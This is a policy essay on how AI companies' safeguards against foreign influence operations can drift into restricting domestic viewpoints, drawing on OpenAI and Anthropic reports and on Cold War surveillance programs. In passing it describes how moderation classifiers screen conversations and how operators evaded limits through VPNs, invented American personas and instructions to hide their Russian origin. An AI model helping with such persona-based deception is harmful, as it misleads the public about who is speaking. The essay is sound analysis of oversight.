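# Keeping AI Content Safeguards from Drifting into Domestic Viewpoint Control

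## What the safeguards do and what counts as drift

AI companies set rules for what people may do with their models and use staff and software to enforce those rules. Part of this work targets influence operations, which are organized, deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Operators now use chatbots to write posts, invent personas and draft progress reports for their employers. In October 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, banned accounts linked to a Russian campaign in Latin America and to an Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, described how the Russian operators had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

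Foreign operators mostly argue about issues that citizens are already arguing about, so a safeguard aimed at an operator can catch a citizen who holds the same opinion. Drift occurs when a safeguard against foreign influence or misuse comes to restrict or expose lawful domestic speech according to viewpoint. A company may expose someone without restricting their posts, by reading through their account, keeping a file on it, or giving their name to the police.

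### One political request, from prompt to public report

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for ten short social media comments saying that data centers are pushing up household electricity bills. Operators in China made requests much like this, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). A retiree in Ohio with a high bill could use the same words to ask for the same comments.

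*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the usage policy that guides training, testing and enforcement for Anthropic's Claude models. Before releasing a model, Anthropic also checks it for political bias by giving it prompts with opposing viewpoints and comparing the answers for accuracy, completeness, consistency and equivalence.

A refusal policy is the set of rules and training that determines which requests a model declines. ChatGPT wrote the Chinese operators' comments about electricity prices. This is unsurprising, since people make that complaint every day and the operators were drawing partly on a regional newspaper's reporting. But it refused when the same operators asked for inflammatory personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li."

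A moderation classifier is a second model that runs alongside the main one and scores text, images or accounts for how likely they are to break a rule. Anthropic builds its classifiers out of Claude models and can run several at once, each checking the user's messages and Claude's replies for a different harm. If a classifier flags something, the company can add instructions to the conversation that steer the answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. An automated influence operation may look like a violation only in aggregate, since a classifier can tell very little from one comment about electricity. Anthropic therefore also condenses many interactions into summaries and examines the summaries together.

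OpenAI does not disclose what prompted its investigation of the Chinese accounts, but most of the evidence it published concerns behavior and has little to do with electricity. The users wrote in Simplified Chinese and kept asking for English output. They reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. They posed as Americans from various backgrounds and uploaded work reports about building social media accounts that platforms would not detect. OpenAI then found the comments on X, posted by accounts that looked inauthentic. It judged that the operators likely belonged to a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments.

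The ban that followed is the most severe step on a scale that also includes warnings and limits on access, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. The company "may" notify the user and give reasons, and the user can appeal by email or through customer support. An Ohio retiree wrongly flagged as an operator would have to start by appealing to the company that made the mistake.

On June 10, 2026, OpenAI published its findings on a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon." It said the posts had drawn little or no engagement and described the underlying debate as legitimate. The behavioral evidence is detailed and the attribution is plausible, but OpenAI was judging accounts on one side of a debate in which it has a commercial interest, using prompts that outsiders cannot examine. OpenAI needs data centers, and it considered the second operation in the same report connected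 to accounts attacking OpenAI itself.

Suspicion of domestic critics was already spreading by then. In June 2026, NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* traced a claim, popular among technology investors, that China was paying Americans to oppose data centers. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a giant Utah project, accused a local nonprofit and a political consultancy of working for the Chinese government. Both denied it. O'Leary had reportedly spoken of millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party, but NPR found that the nonprofit's 2024 revenue was around $200,000, about what it had been for a decade. Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already." A Gallup poll had found that 71% of Americans opposed data center construction in their communities. An opinion that common is almost useless as a sign of foreign origin, because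 nearly everyone who voices it is an ordinary citizen.

### Viewpoint, subject and conduct

Viewpoint discrimination means treating speech on the same subject differently because of the opinion it expresses. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Viewpoint Discrimination* illustrates this with two hypothetical ordinances. One banning all speech about the Iraq War would restrict a subject, while one banning only criticism of the war would restrict a viewpoint. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a viewpoint restriction that made it a crime to display signs criticizing a foreign government near its embassy.

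When a government restricts or compels speech, American courts presume that rules singling out a subject or an opinion are invalid, according to *Content Under Pressure* (2022). But the Supreme Court has called viewpoint discrimination an "egregious" form of content discrimination, because it involves the government taking sides.

Restrictions on conduct are treated differently, but a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it that. In March 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, about a Colorado law that barred licensed counselors from using talk therapy to change a minor's gender identity or sexual attraction but allowed talk that supported a gender transition. The majority held that the counselor's therapy consisted of speech and that the law discriminated by viewpoint. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar (2026)* quotes Justice Gorsuch as writing,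 "The First Amendment is no word game." SCOTUSblog reported that the counselor's freedom to say other things, such as criticizing the ban, did not help Colorado's case. Justice Kagan thought a law that restricted the subject without favoring a side would have been a closer case. Justice Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have upheld the law as regulation of health professionals.

The same distinctions apply to an AI company's rules. A ban on running forty accounts under invented names regulates conduct, whatever the accounts post. A rule against writing any election material restricts a subject. A rule that lets a model write that data centers lower electricity bills, but not that they raise them, restricts a viewpoint, even if the company files it under "inauthentic behavior."

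Neutral wording is not enough to prevent viewpoint control either. Cincinnati once banned overnight displays on its central square except those it sponsored or co-sponsored. The ordinance didn't mention any viewpoint, but it left officials free to accept the Kiwanis Club and reject a Jewish congregation and the Ku Klux Klan. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1993. An enforcement team could get the same result from a neutrally worded rule by investigating only one side's accounts.

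### Why a private company's choices still matter

The First Amendment binds governments but not companies. The law professor Danielle Citron makes this point early in *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018), writing that online platforms are private actors with "enormous freedom" over how they treat extremist speech. The Constitution would also allow an AI company to help only one party's supporters. Calling a company's conduct "viewpoint discrimination" therefore describes what it does, without implying that it broke the law.

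There are still two good reasons to care. First, a handful of companies serve a very large share of the people who use AI, and refusals happen in private conversations, where nobody else can see the pattern. Second, officials who could never pass a law against an opinion may be able to persuade a company to suppress it, and the speaker may never learn of the request. Courts have their own tests for when such persuasion becomes unconstitutional coercion.

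Some dissatisfied users can switch to another model, such as an open-weight model that runs on their own computers, but professional operators can do this more easily than a retiree can. OpenAI has reported that China's "cyber special operations" emphasize locally run Chinese models, so a heavy-handed filter may drive operators to other models while still restricting ordinary citizens.

### Four routes of drift

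A safeguard can drift because its rule widens, because its errors fall unevenly, because someone reuses the data it collects, or because officials apply pressure. These causes overlap in practice, but they leave different traces, and someone who suspects drift needs to know what to look for.

A rule widens when its enforcers apply it beyond the problem that justified it. In 2016 the European Union's justice commissioner, Věra Jourová, faulted platforms that had signed an agreement on illegal hate speech for failing to remove "fake news" as well. Comparing dated versions of a rule with the cases enforced under it can reveal this widening. A new category is a bad sign if it is defined by a claim ("data centers raise bills") instead of a behavior ("one person posing as forty"). If the text and the kinds of cases enforced stay the same for years, that is evidence against widening.

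Even if a rule never changes, it can produce more errors against one side than the other. Facebook temporarily blocked Shaun King, a Black Lives Matter activist, after he posted a racist message that someone had sent him. His case shows how a system can mistake a complaint about abuse for the abuse itself, but one case isn't enough to establish a bias against a viewpoint. To test for bias, researchers have to compare innocent requests or posts that differ only in viewpoint and count how often the system wrongly flags each side. Similar false positive rates would be evidence against drift. Ban totals alone can't establish whether a system has drifted, because an even-handed rule will ban more accounts from a side that runs more fake ones.

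People reuse data after the original decision, often in another office. Citron's example is the American fusion centers, partnerships between federal, state and local agencies that began by combating terrorism and over time expanded to cover all crimes, threats and hazards. An AI company's records of user conversations are at least as tempting to reuse. Search logs, deletion records and lists of what the company handed to others would show whether staff had used investigation files for new purposes. Logs that tie each search to the original inquiry would be evidence against such reuse. The absence of a scandal would be weak evidence, since people seldom find out that someone has searched their records, and the best-documented abuses, those of the intelligence agencies, stayed secret for years.

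Timing is the main evidence that official pressure changed what a platform removes. A British security and immigration minister argued that platforms should block terrorist material even when it was legal, because people did not want to see "unsavoury" content. Showing that such a demand worked requires dated contacts, a threat or an inducement, and a change that followed, ideally at a company that had previously refused. Proof that the company had decided before the contact, or that it regularly turns down similar requests, suggests that the demand did not cause the change. When Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded in 2008 that YouTube remove hundreds of Al-Qaeda videos, YouTube took down eighty under its own terms and left many others up. Citron treats this as an example of a company resisting pressure.

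### Censorship creep

Citron gives the most developed account available of how these things combine. She describes "censorship creep," the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals, and bases her account on what happened in Europe after the 2015 terrorist attacks.

Drift begins with a vague definition. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed with the European Commission to review reports of hate speech within twenty-four hours and remove whatever broke their terms of service. The agreement covered incitement to "hatred" against protected groups. Citron points out that this could include criticism of the Catholic Church for covering up child abuse, or of Islamic fundamentalism for its treatment of women. Even the twelve organizations that tested the agreement for the Commission seem to have interpreted it differently from one another. Platforms removed about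 60% of what some of them reported and 5% of what others reported.

Shared systems then spread each decision to other companies. The four companies announced a common database of hashes for "violent terrorist imagery." Hashes are digital fingerprints that let software recognize a known image or video. Each company promised to review matches under its own policies. Citron doubts that this would last, because small firms cannot afford to review every match and would be inclined to delete automatically. A shared list also gives governments one place to apply pressure.

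Governments were also pressing the companies to act. Technology executives had at first rejected the database, partly for fear that governments would use it against critics. They reversed course six months later, one day before the Commission published a review in which it complained that the companies had examined only 40% of hate speech reports within a day and removed 28% of the reported speech. Jourová warned that they would have to act quickly if they wanted to show that an approach without legislation could work. Deleting reported speech is the easy way to respond to that kind of threat, especially under a twenty-four-hour deadline.

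When a platform removes a post for breaking its terms of service, the post disappears worldwide, including in countries whose governments could not lawfully have removed it. If a French court rules against a post, by contrast, the platform can block it only in France. When officials request a removal through the company's complaint system rather than a court, there may also be no public trace of their involvement.

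The dates are strong evidence that pressure changed the companies' policies. Citron's evidence that companies removed political posts as a result is weaker. She writes that creep "is already happening," but there she documents officials demanding more than the agreement covered. She does not count political posts that companies removed because of it. The database was new, and much of her discussion of it is about what could happen.

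She proposes four remedies:

- **Clear definitions.** Companies should say exactly what they ban, with examples, and publish the definitions so that officials can see the limits.
- **Accountability for official requests.** Officials, and groups acting for them, should identify themselves and use a separate channel. Moderators should start from a presumption against removal, explain their decisions and send every approval to a second reviewer. Users should get notice and an appeal. For the hash database, Citron suggests refusing government contributions outright, or requiring senior staff to approve them.
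- **Transparency.** Companies should report the number, subject and outcome of informal government requests as well as legal orders. Twitter had made a start, disclosing 716 government reports about terrorism-related content, covering 5,929 accounts, for the second half of 2016.
- **Ombudsmen.** People with a background in journalism should check whether official requests would suppress news.

In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, Citron argues that a government's complaint deserves more suspicion than anyone else's because, although ordinary people can be hecklers too, governments can silence dissent systematically. She also considers different terms of service for different countries, which would keep European rules in Europe but make the internet more fragmented. The program's weak point is that it relies on self-restraint by the same companies that had just given way. Citron more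 or less accepts this. She thinks laws against creep are unlikely, and concedes that the twenty-four-hour promise would make extra review difficult and expensive.

### When a wider rule is justified

The main reply to Citron is that people often widen a rule on purpose, for good reasons. In an example from her own article, major platforms did not ban nude images posted without the subject's consent until advocates campaigned and prominent victims spoke out in 2014. Few would call that change creep. Anthropic made a similar change on a smaller scale. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so it added new detection methods and an option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. If every extension counted as drift, companies could never respond to a harm they had failed to foresee.

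Citron allows that creep "can have benefits," and she notes that PhotoDNA, which uses hashes to find child sexual abuse images, had not turned into a tool for censoring other material. She attributes this to the images being easy to define and illegal in themselves, and to an expert organization managing the database. Identifying terrorist content depends much more on context, since the same footage may be propaganda in one post and news in another. Influence operations look more like terrorist content, and may be even harder to identify, because a comment about electricity bills can be identical whether a Chinese contractor or an Ohio retiree wrote it.

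So a safeguard that has widened has not necessarily drifted. That depends on what new harm prompted the change and whether the new rule would apply equally to someone with the opposite opinion. Suppose that OpenAI, after catching the data center campaign, began flagging accounts that mass-produce comments in the voices of invented residents, on any side of any local dispute. That rule would be wider, but for a good reason. If OpenAI instead trained a classifier to flag the claim that data centers raise electricity bills, it would have drifted, even if the classifier caught some real operators.

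## How searches for foreign influence became files on Americans

During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies repeatedly looked for foreign direction behind domestic protest. They found very little, and ended up with records on hundreds of thousands of Americans. Much of what the public knows about this comes from a Senate committee that Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, chaired in 1975 and 1976. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) accepted that many of the programs began for real security reasons and that some prevented violence.

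### COINTELPRO

The FBI started COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program," in 1956. Its first target was the Communist Party USA, which the Bureau regarded as an instrument of the Soviet Union. Over the next twelve years the FBI added the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, Black nationalists, and finally the "New Left" of students and antiwar activists. By then the program was no longer confined to suspected foreign threats, since nobody thought that Moscow ran the Klan.

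The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the program's name a misnomer, because counterintelligence means defending against foreign spies and the FBI was running covert operations against Americans. Agents tried to stop people from speaking, teaching, publishing and meeting. They contacted employers and stirred up quarrels between groups. They also publicized alleged "Communist infiltration," using the suspicion that had justified investigating a group to discredit it.

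The main internal rule required field offices to get approval from headquarters for each operation. Agents proposed 3,247 actions and carried out 2,370 of them. The rule did little to limit who could become a target, because the categories were so loose. The supervisor of the New Left program testified that nobody had ever strictly defined the term. The Black nationalist program covered Martin Luther King Jr.'s Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was committed to nonviolence.

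The FBI also ran long investigations into whether Communists had infiltrated lawful organizations. It investigated the NAACP for more than twenty-five years. According to the Church Committee, agents reported in the first year that the NAACP tended to avoid Communists, and nothing they found later contradicted this. The investigation of Martin Luther King Jr. also began with alleged Communist influence. By 1964 the FBI was trying to discredit King personally, and that November it mailed him tapes from its hidden microphones.

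COINTELPRO ended because outsiders exposed it. In March 1971, burglars took documents from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, closed the centralized program within weeks but allowed for similar operations case by case. The FBI also kept collecting information. It opened 65,000 domestic intelligence files in 1972 and eventually had more than 500,000 at headquarters alone.

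### Operation CHAOS

The law that created the CIA in 1947 denied it police powers and internal security functions, so domestic protest was a matter for the FBI. But in the summer of 1967, after riots in American cities and growing protests against the Vietnam War, President Lyndon Johnson pressed the CIA's director, Richard Helms, to find out whether foreigners were behind the unrest. In August the agency set up a small group to investigate, later code-named CHAOS.

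*Special Operations Group*, a chapter of the June 1975 report by the presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller, describes in detail what followed. The commission thought the assignment was bound to cause trouble, because finding out whether foreigners directed the movement required learning who belonged to it and whom they dealt with, and those people were mostly Americans.

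The CIA began with a study of the peace movement's international connections. Officers asked every clandestine station abroad and every branch of the intelligence community for whatever material they had, and the FBI supplied most of it. The analysts found little evidence of foreign involvement and none of significant foreign funding. Helms delivered the study to Johnson on November 15, 1967, and the CHAOS group kept the data. Five days later the CIA began another study, on demonstration techniques around the world, gathering material in the same way.

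Demands for more coverage grew with the demonstrations of 1968. The CIA asked European intelligence services to help monitor Americans abroad. A CIA paper, "Restless Youth," traced student radicalism to social and political alienation at home. One version had a section on American students. When Helms sent that version to Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, in February 1969, he warned that the subject was outside the CIA's charter and that disclosure would embarrass everyone concerned.

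On June 20, 1969, Tom Charles Huston, an aide in Nixon's White House, asked the CIA to report within ten days on foreign communist support for protest movements. He suggested that earlier reports had exposed weaknesses in the agency's collection, and asked what gaps remained and how to achieve the fullest possible coverage. The CIA replied that communists encouraged the movements through propaganda and international conferences, but that there was very little evidence of funding or training, and no evidence of direction or control.

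In September Helms ordered every part of the agency to support CHAOS, and by October the group was recruiting its own agents. The CIA reported again in June 1970, this time drawing on all available intelligence sources, and once more in January 1971. Both reports reached the same conclusion as before. The Rockefeller Commission found that the agency had kept adding resources to CHAOS as it tried "to support and to confirm the validity of its conclusion."

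The rule against domestic spying weakened more gradually. In March 1968 Helms rejected a plan to plant agents in American peace and Black Power groups. Another CIA office later prepared agents for foreign missions by having them first mix with the American left, which one officer called "reddening." These agents had instructions not to collect domestic intelligence, but their handlers regularly questioned them about what they had seen, partly to test their accuracy, and passed the notes to CHAOS. One agent became an officer of a protest group. Another advised a congressional campaign and reported on its private discussions.

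CHAOS's own agents were mostly for work abroad, but it used three to collect information inside the United States. In 1971 it sent one to Washington to get close to the organizers of the May Day antiwar demonstrations. Helms testified that he did not know about this domestic work.

The files grew even faster than the spying. CHAOS analysts entered every name they came across into a computer index called HYDRA. In a passage reproduced by the ACLU of Massachusetts, the Church Committee said the analysts did not filter the material before it entered the permanent record. A person mentioned in passing was therefore as easy to look up as the subject of a report. The committee estimated that CHAOS had indexed 300,000 Americans and kept files on 7,500 of them, about one in forty. The Rockefeller Commission counted 7,200 files on citizens, out of some 13,000 in all.

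CHAOS opened a file on Grove Press because the company had published a book by Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union. Analysts also clipped reviews for the file of *I Am Curious Yellow*, a sexually explicit film that Grove Press had produced.

The other organizations that the commission named were largely antiwar, left-wing or Black groups, including Women's Strike for Peace and Clergy and Laymen Concerned About Vietnam. Much of this slant arose because the White House had not asked whether foreigners were directing people who supported the war. Army intelligence searched more widely and was less one-sided. The Church Committee found that the Army had files on about 100,000 Americans and as many organizations, including the conservative John Birch Society and Young Americans for Freedom as well as the NAACP.

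CHAOS staff worked from a vaulted basement, and the CIA kept the program's files from its inspector general. The Rockefeller Commission found no sign that anyone had consulted the CIA's general counsel about it. In 1971, a group of fourteen middle managers questioned the program in two memoranda, and one division wanted "nothing to do" with it. According to a December 1972 memorandum summarizing his view, Helms believed CHAOS could not stop just because some employees disliked it.

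By then the war and the protests were winding down, and so was CHAOS. In August 1973 the new director, William Colby, restricted it to collecting information abroad about foreign activities. Officers were to focus on foreign organizations and deal with their American contacts only incidentally, whereas CHAOS had usually started with an American protester and looked for a foreign connection. Colby repeated the new limits the following year in *Termination of CHAOS Program*, a cable announcing the program's end.

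### MINARET

CHAOS also gave names to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. NSA analysts used "watch lists" of names and phrases to pick out useful messages. In the early 1960s, some lists included Americans who had dealings with Cuba. The Secret Service also submitted the names of the president and others it protected so that analysts could watch for threats to them. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* dates the major change to October 20, 1967, when General William Yarborough, the Army's intelligence chief, asked for information about foreign control of American "peace" and "Black Power" groups. A senior NSA official testified that the request was unprecedented.

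The NSA required one end of any communication it intercepted to be abroad, and an intelligence directive excluded private messages between Americans. The agency still searched international traffic for Americans' names, and about a tenth of the resulting reports came from messages between two Americans. It mostly let whoever submitted a name decide whether the request was proper.

In July 1969, less than two years after Yarborough's request, the NSA wrote a charter for the program under the code name MINARET. One clause covered foreigners trying to influence Americans who might stir up disturbances. Another covered Americans whose activities "may result in civil disturbances." It didn't mention a foreign connection, so the program no longer required one.

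Between 1967 and 1973, about 1,200 American names appeared on the civil disturbance list, 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA produced roughly 2,000 reports from the lists. That figure probably understates the total, because the agency had destroyed the material it collected before the fall of 1969. Each name could bring in many other people, since analysts might select any message to, from or about the person listed. The NSA intercepted a magazine correspondent's dispatch from Southeast Asia, messages about a peace concert, and even a pro-war activist's invitations to speakers for a rally. The Church Committee found no evidence of significant foreign support or control.

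The courts helped end MINARET without ruling on it. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to wiretap domestic groups on national security grounds. The next year, prosecutors dropped a criminal case rather than reveal that the NSA had intercepted some of the defendants' messages. Attorney General Elliot Richardson then told the agency that the watch lists were of questionable legality. It stopped accepting Americans' names in the fall of 1973, though no statute expressly prohibited it from starting again.

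### SHAMROCK

Some of those intercepts came from private companies. During World War II, military censors had access to all international telegrams. In August 1945 the Army asked three telegraph companies to let it keep copying foreign governments' messages. The companies' lawyers advised them not to. An ITT official refused, but the Army's representatives returned and suggested to a vice president that ITT would not want to be the only company not cooperating. All three agreed, on condition that the attorney general would protect them.

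Operation SHAMROCK lasted until May 1975. According to the NSA, the operation's original purpose was to obtain the coded telegrams of certain foreign targets. But RCA Global and ITT handed over virtually all their international telegrams, so only the government's sorting separated Americans' telegrams from those of foreign embassies. The government first sorted them by hand. In the 1960s the companies switched to magnetic tape and the NSA began sorting electronically, which also let it pick out the telegrams of Americans on its watch lists. In the operation's last few years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month.

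The companies asked for legal assurances again in 1947 and 1949. The Church Committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked whether the government was limiting itself to foreign targets. Western Union International gave the NSA only the messages of foreign targets, plus all its traffic with one country. So a company could cooperate and still withhold most of its customers' telegrams.

Outsiders struggled to learn any of this. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalled that the committee assigned him and one colleague to investigate the NSA. The agency did not confirm the program when the committee first asked in June 1975, and gave no detailed account until September.

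### Why finding nothing led to more searching

An investigator can prove that a movement has a foreign connection by finding one, but proving that it has none is much harder because anyone not yet examined might have one.

Suppose a movement has 10,000 members, one of whom is a foreign agent. If investigators pick 1,000 members at random and never fail to recognize an agent, they still have a 90% chance of finding nothing. To reduce that to 5%, they would have to examine 9,500 people. But if they only want to know whether foreigners control a substantial part of the movement, say one member in twenty, they need to examine only 60. If foreigners did control that many, a random sample of 60 would have only about a 5% chance of missing them all.

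The CIA had a reasonable answer to the more modest question by November 1967, but the White House kept treating it as a sign that the agency had not looked hard enough. Huston's request to identify every gap in coverage could never be fully met, because the CIA would always know less about some protesters than others. Each study also produced names for the CIA to follow up in the next one.

Foreign control might run through a few leaders who hide it well, and a random sample of members would probably miss them. This is a serious objection to the arithmetic, but examining more ordinary protesters is an inefficient way to find such leaders. Watching the foreign intelligence service to see whom it pays or instructs makes more sense, and is close to the rule Colby eventually adopted.

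The demand for proof that no foreign power was behind the protests gave the CIA a reason to keep collecting after every negative report, but it does not explain all the surveillance. COINTELPRO spread through loose categories, while SHAMROCK gave the NSA a store of telegrams that it could search for new purposes. Even CHAOS may have grown partly because the White House wanted information about its opponents. CHAOS activity declined as the protests did, although the CIA had been reporting much the same findings for years, which suggests that anxiety about the protests mattered more than evidence of foreign control.

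### How officials defended the programs

Officials argued that they were responding to real violence and to orders from their superiors. The Church Committee largely accepted this as an explanation, noting that the public and all branches of government had supported some of the programs' central aims. Neither party was solely to blame, since CHAOS and MINARET both ran under Johnson, a Democrat, and Nixon, a Republican.

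In NSA (1975), the agency's director, Lew Allen, told the committee that the watch lists were a response to other agencies' requirements. He also testified that NSA intelligence had helped prevent a major terrorist act and stop large drug shipments. Those would be substantial benefits, but neither involved foreign control of a protest group. Raymond Wannall, a senior FBI intelligence official, testified that the names the Bureau supplied had produced very little of value.

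Clarence Kelley, the FBI's director in 1973, argued that MINARET was different from a wiretap because the NSA did not target particular people. The Church Committee found this hard to defend, since the FBI had sent the NSA people's names. Many of the people on the FBI's list were simply protesters, although Kelley said they were known to be involved in illegal and violent activity.

CHAOS officers said they kept their files secret partly to protect the people in them. They restricted access and kept the CHAOS names out of the CIA's central index. But these limits also hid the files from anyone who might have questioned whether the CIA should have them. Privacy rules that prevent outside review can protect an agency more than the people it watches.

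### AI companies have less power and more text

An AI company cannot do most of what the FBI did to King. It has no police powers, and it cannot lawfully break into offices or open people's mail. It can ban users, publish accusations against them or report them to the authorities. These powers are serious but much narrower, and a company also has to worry about losing customers.

However, a company that runs a chatbot may already have the text it would need. CHAOS had to obtain letters, telegrams and informants' reports, and its analysts could not keep up. In September 1969 Helms described a backlog of undigested information as its main problem, though the backlog accidentally protected the people whose information was in it. A language model can read and summarize conversations far faster than the CHAOS analysts could, so a company could widen a search without recruiting agents.

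The question a company asks therefore affects whose conversations it has to examine. When OpenAI investigated the Chinese operators who posted about data centers, it had to decide whether certain accounts belonged to a deceptive foreign campaign. It could answer that from the accounts' behavior and then stop. If an official or an investor in data centers had instead asked how much of the opposition was Chinese, OpenAI would have had to look through the conversations of Americans who oppose data centers. If it then reported "very little," it could expect the same reply that the CIA received.

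There is no public evidence that an AI company has carried out such a search. OpenAI also published its finding that the campaign had attracted little or no engagement, whereas the CIA did not publish its early studies of the peace movement. Publishing such findings makes it easier for outsiders to challenge exaggerated claims of foreign influence.

The telegraph companies are a closer precedent than the CIA. They had no police powers either, and although they had good reason to think the government's request was illegal, they handed over their customers' messages for almost thirty years.

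## Writing the rule: conduct, speaker or opinion

MINARET's 1969 charter covered Americans whose activities might cause disturbances, and one of its clauses required no foreign connection. An AI company faces a similar problem when it writes its usage policy. It can ban certain speakers, such as anyone working for the Russian government; conduct, such as posting under forty invented names; or content, such as the claim that data centers raise electricity bills.

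The choice of rule makes little difference to the Chinese operators who wrote about data centers. OpenAI does not serve China, so a rule about speakers would have excluded them. They also posed as Americans, which would have broken a rule about conduct. The choice matters much more to the Ohio retiree, who would break only a rule against the claim.

### Banning speakers

A company can ban speakers by location without knowing their opinions. OpenAI closes its services to Russia, so it turns away a user in Moscow who wants a recipe as well as one who writes propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. The users reached ChatGPT through VPNs and told it to hide any signs that they were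 Russian. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. But once it had placed the users in Russia, it could have banned them without considering anything they wrote.

People outside Russia are harder to classify. A few real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the operators. If a rule covers anyone "linked to" a foreign government, the company has to decide whether that includes a conference speaker, a freelance translator or a reader who shares the institute's posts. It can only find out who has such links by investigating people's contacts, as the CIA did in CHAOS.

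A ban on foreign speakers also misses Americans who run fake accounts, and a ban based on location shuts out Russian dissidents along with the government they oppose.

### Banning conduct

Someone who sees forty complaints, apparently from forty neighbors, will reasonably conclude that many neighbors are unhappy. If one person wrote all forty, the reader has been misled, whichever side the complaints were on. A rule against this kind of deception has the practical advantage that honest users can comply without changing their opinions, because it only forbids pretending to be other people.

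Ordinary politics also involves anonymity, coordination and automation. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers under the name "Publius," and in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) the Supreme Court protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets. Unions coordinate when they give members a template letter. Someone who writes poor English may let a chatbot write every post. A rule against any of these practices would therefore catch many citizens, so it needs to apply only when the conduct also creates a false impression, for instance about who is paying or how many people agree.

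Even a word like "deceptive" can be read broadly. OpenAI's definition of a covert influence operation covers people who hide their "true identity or intentions." Investigators can often check an identity, but hidden intentions are a much looser test because lobbyists and candidates routinely conceal some of theirs.

AI companies also see less of their users' conduct than social media platforms do. If someone asks a model for ten comments in ten voices, the company may never learn where the comments end up. A novelist or a teacher could make the same request. The company can investigate the account further, which risks the user's privacy, or judge the request by its content.

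### Banning claims

A company can apply a content rule to the text of a single message without knowing anything about the sender. Such a rule makes most sense where the harm is the same whoever is speaking. A post with the wrong election date may cause people to miss the vote, whether it came from St. Petersburg or from a confused neighbor. The correct date is also set officially, and no political party is committed to a different one.

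The text of most political claims does not show whether the speaker is an operator, and better software would not change that. Suppose fifty operators and fifty thousand residents make the same claim about electricity bills. A classifier that recognized the claim perfectly and attributed every instance to an operator would be wrong about the speaker about 999 times in 1,000.

The claim may also come to be taken seriously. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made. It stopped that May, as officials and scientists were giving more attention to a possible laboratory origin. In the meantime, people who wanted to make the claim could comply only by keeping quiet about it.

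All three kinds of rule can affect the wrong people, but content rules are the most likely to catch domestic opinion. A speaker rule can affect citizens because of their associations, and a conduct rule can affect them because of habits they share with operators. A content rule affects everyone who agrees with the operator, and it usually restricts one side of a debate.

### What the companies prohibit

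OpenAI keeps a broad ban on campaign material. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and "foreign or domestic election interference." Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as creating or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Users may get help with a speech that a person will deliver, but they may not produce campaign emails or tailor messages to groups of voters, even if a human reviews the messages first. The ban covers private citizens as well as official campaigns.

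This rule restricts a subject and applies equally to every party, but its boundaries are odd. Ten comments about electricity bills would not count as campaigning under OpenAI's definition. The same ten comments might count if the retiree's county put a new data center on the ballot, depending on how many comments OpenAI thinks make a "scaled" message.

OpenAI introduced the restriction as a precaution. Before the 2024 elections, it said it would not allow campaigning applications until it knew more about how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) keeps the ban while the public, campaigns, companies and policymakers "work to develop norms." Neither reason includes a test for when the ban should end.

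Anthropic first widened its rule on political use and then narrowed it. In 2023 it barred businesses from using its models for political campaigning, advocacy or lobbying. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) extended the ban to individuals and to promoting any political "issue or position." Read literally, the policy prohibited a retiree from asking Claude for a letter to the city council about electricity bills.

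Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) acknowledged that the blanket ban had limited legitimate policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 the company prohibited political uses that deceived people, disrupted democratic processes or involved targeting voters. By April 2026 it was testing whether its models would help with legitimate political work. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) includes creating campaign content among the requests Claude should fulfill.

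The latest revision of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026. According to the company's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), it had found state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Anthropic had already banned this, but the rules were scattered across several sections. It combined them into one section on deceptive campaigns, which covers both commercial and political deception. The *Usage Policy* now prohibits using fake personas or outlets to mislead people about a message's origin or "how widely a view is held." It also prohibits hiding who sponsored a message meant to influence public opinion. These are conduct rules, and they apply equally to a domestic political consultancy and a foreign ministry.

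Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's new policy with the previous version and found that a ban on targeting voters using personal data had been removed. The new policy also gives Anthropic more discretion by letting it act when it suspects a violation, rather than when it learns of one. It adds milder penalties, including a warning, and states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user broke a rule. Acting on suspicion may be unavoidable because a company rarely has proof of who is behind an account, but it makes the evidence for that suspicion more important.

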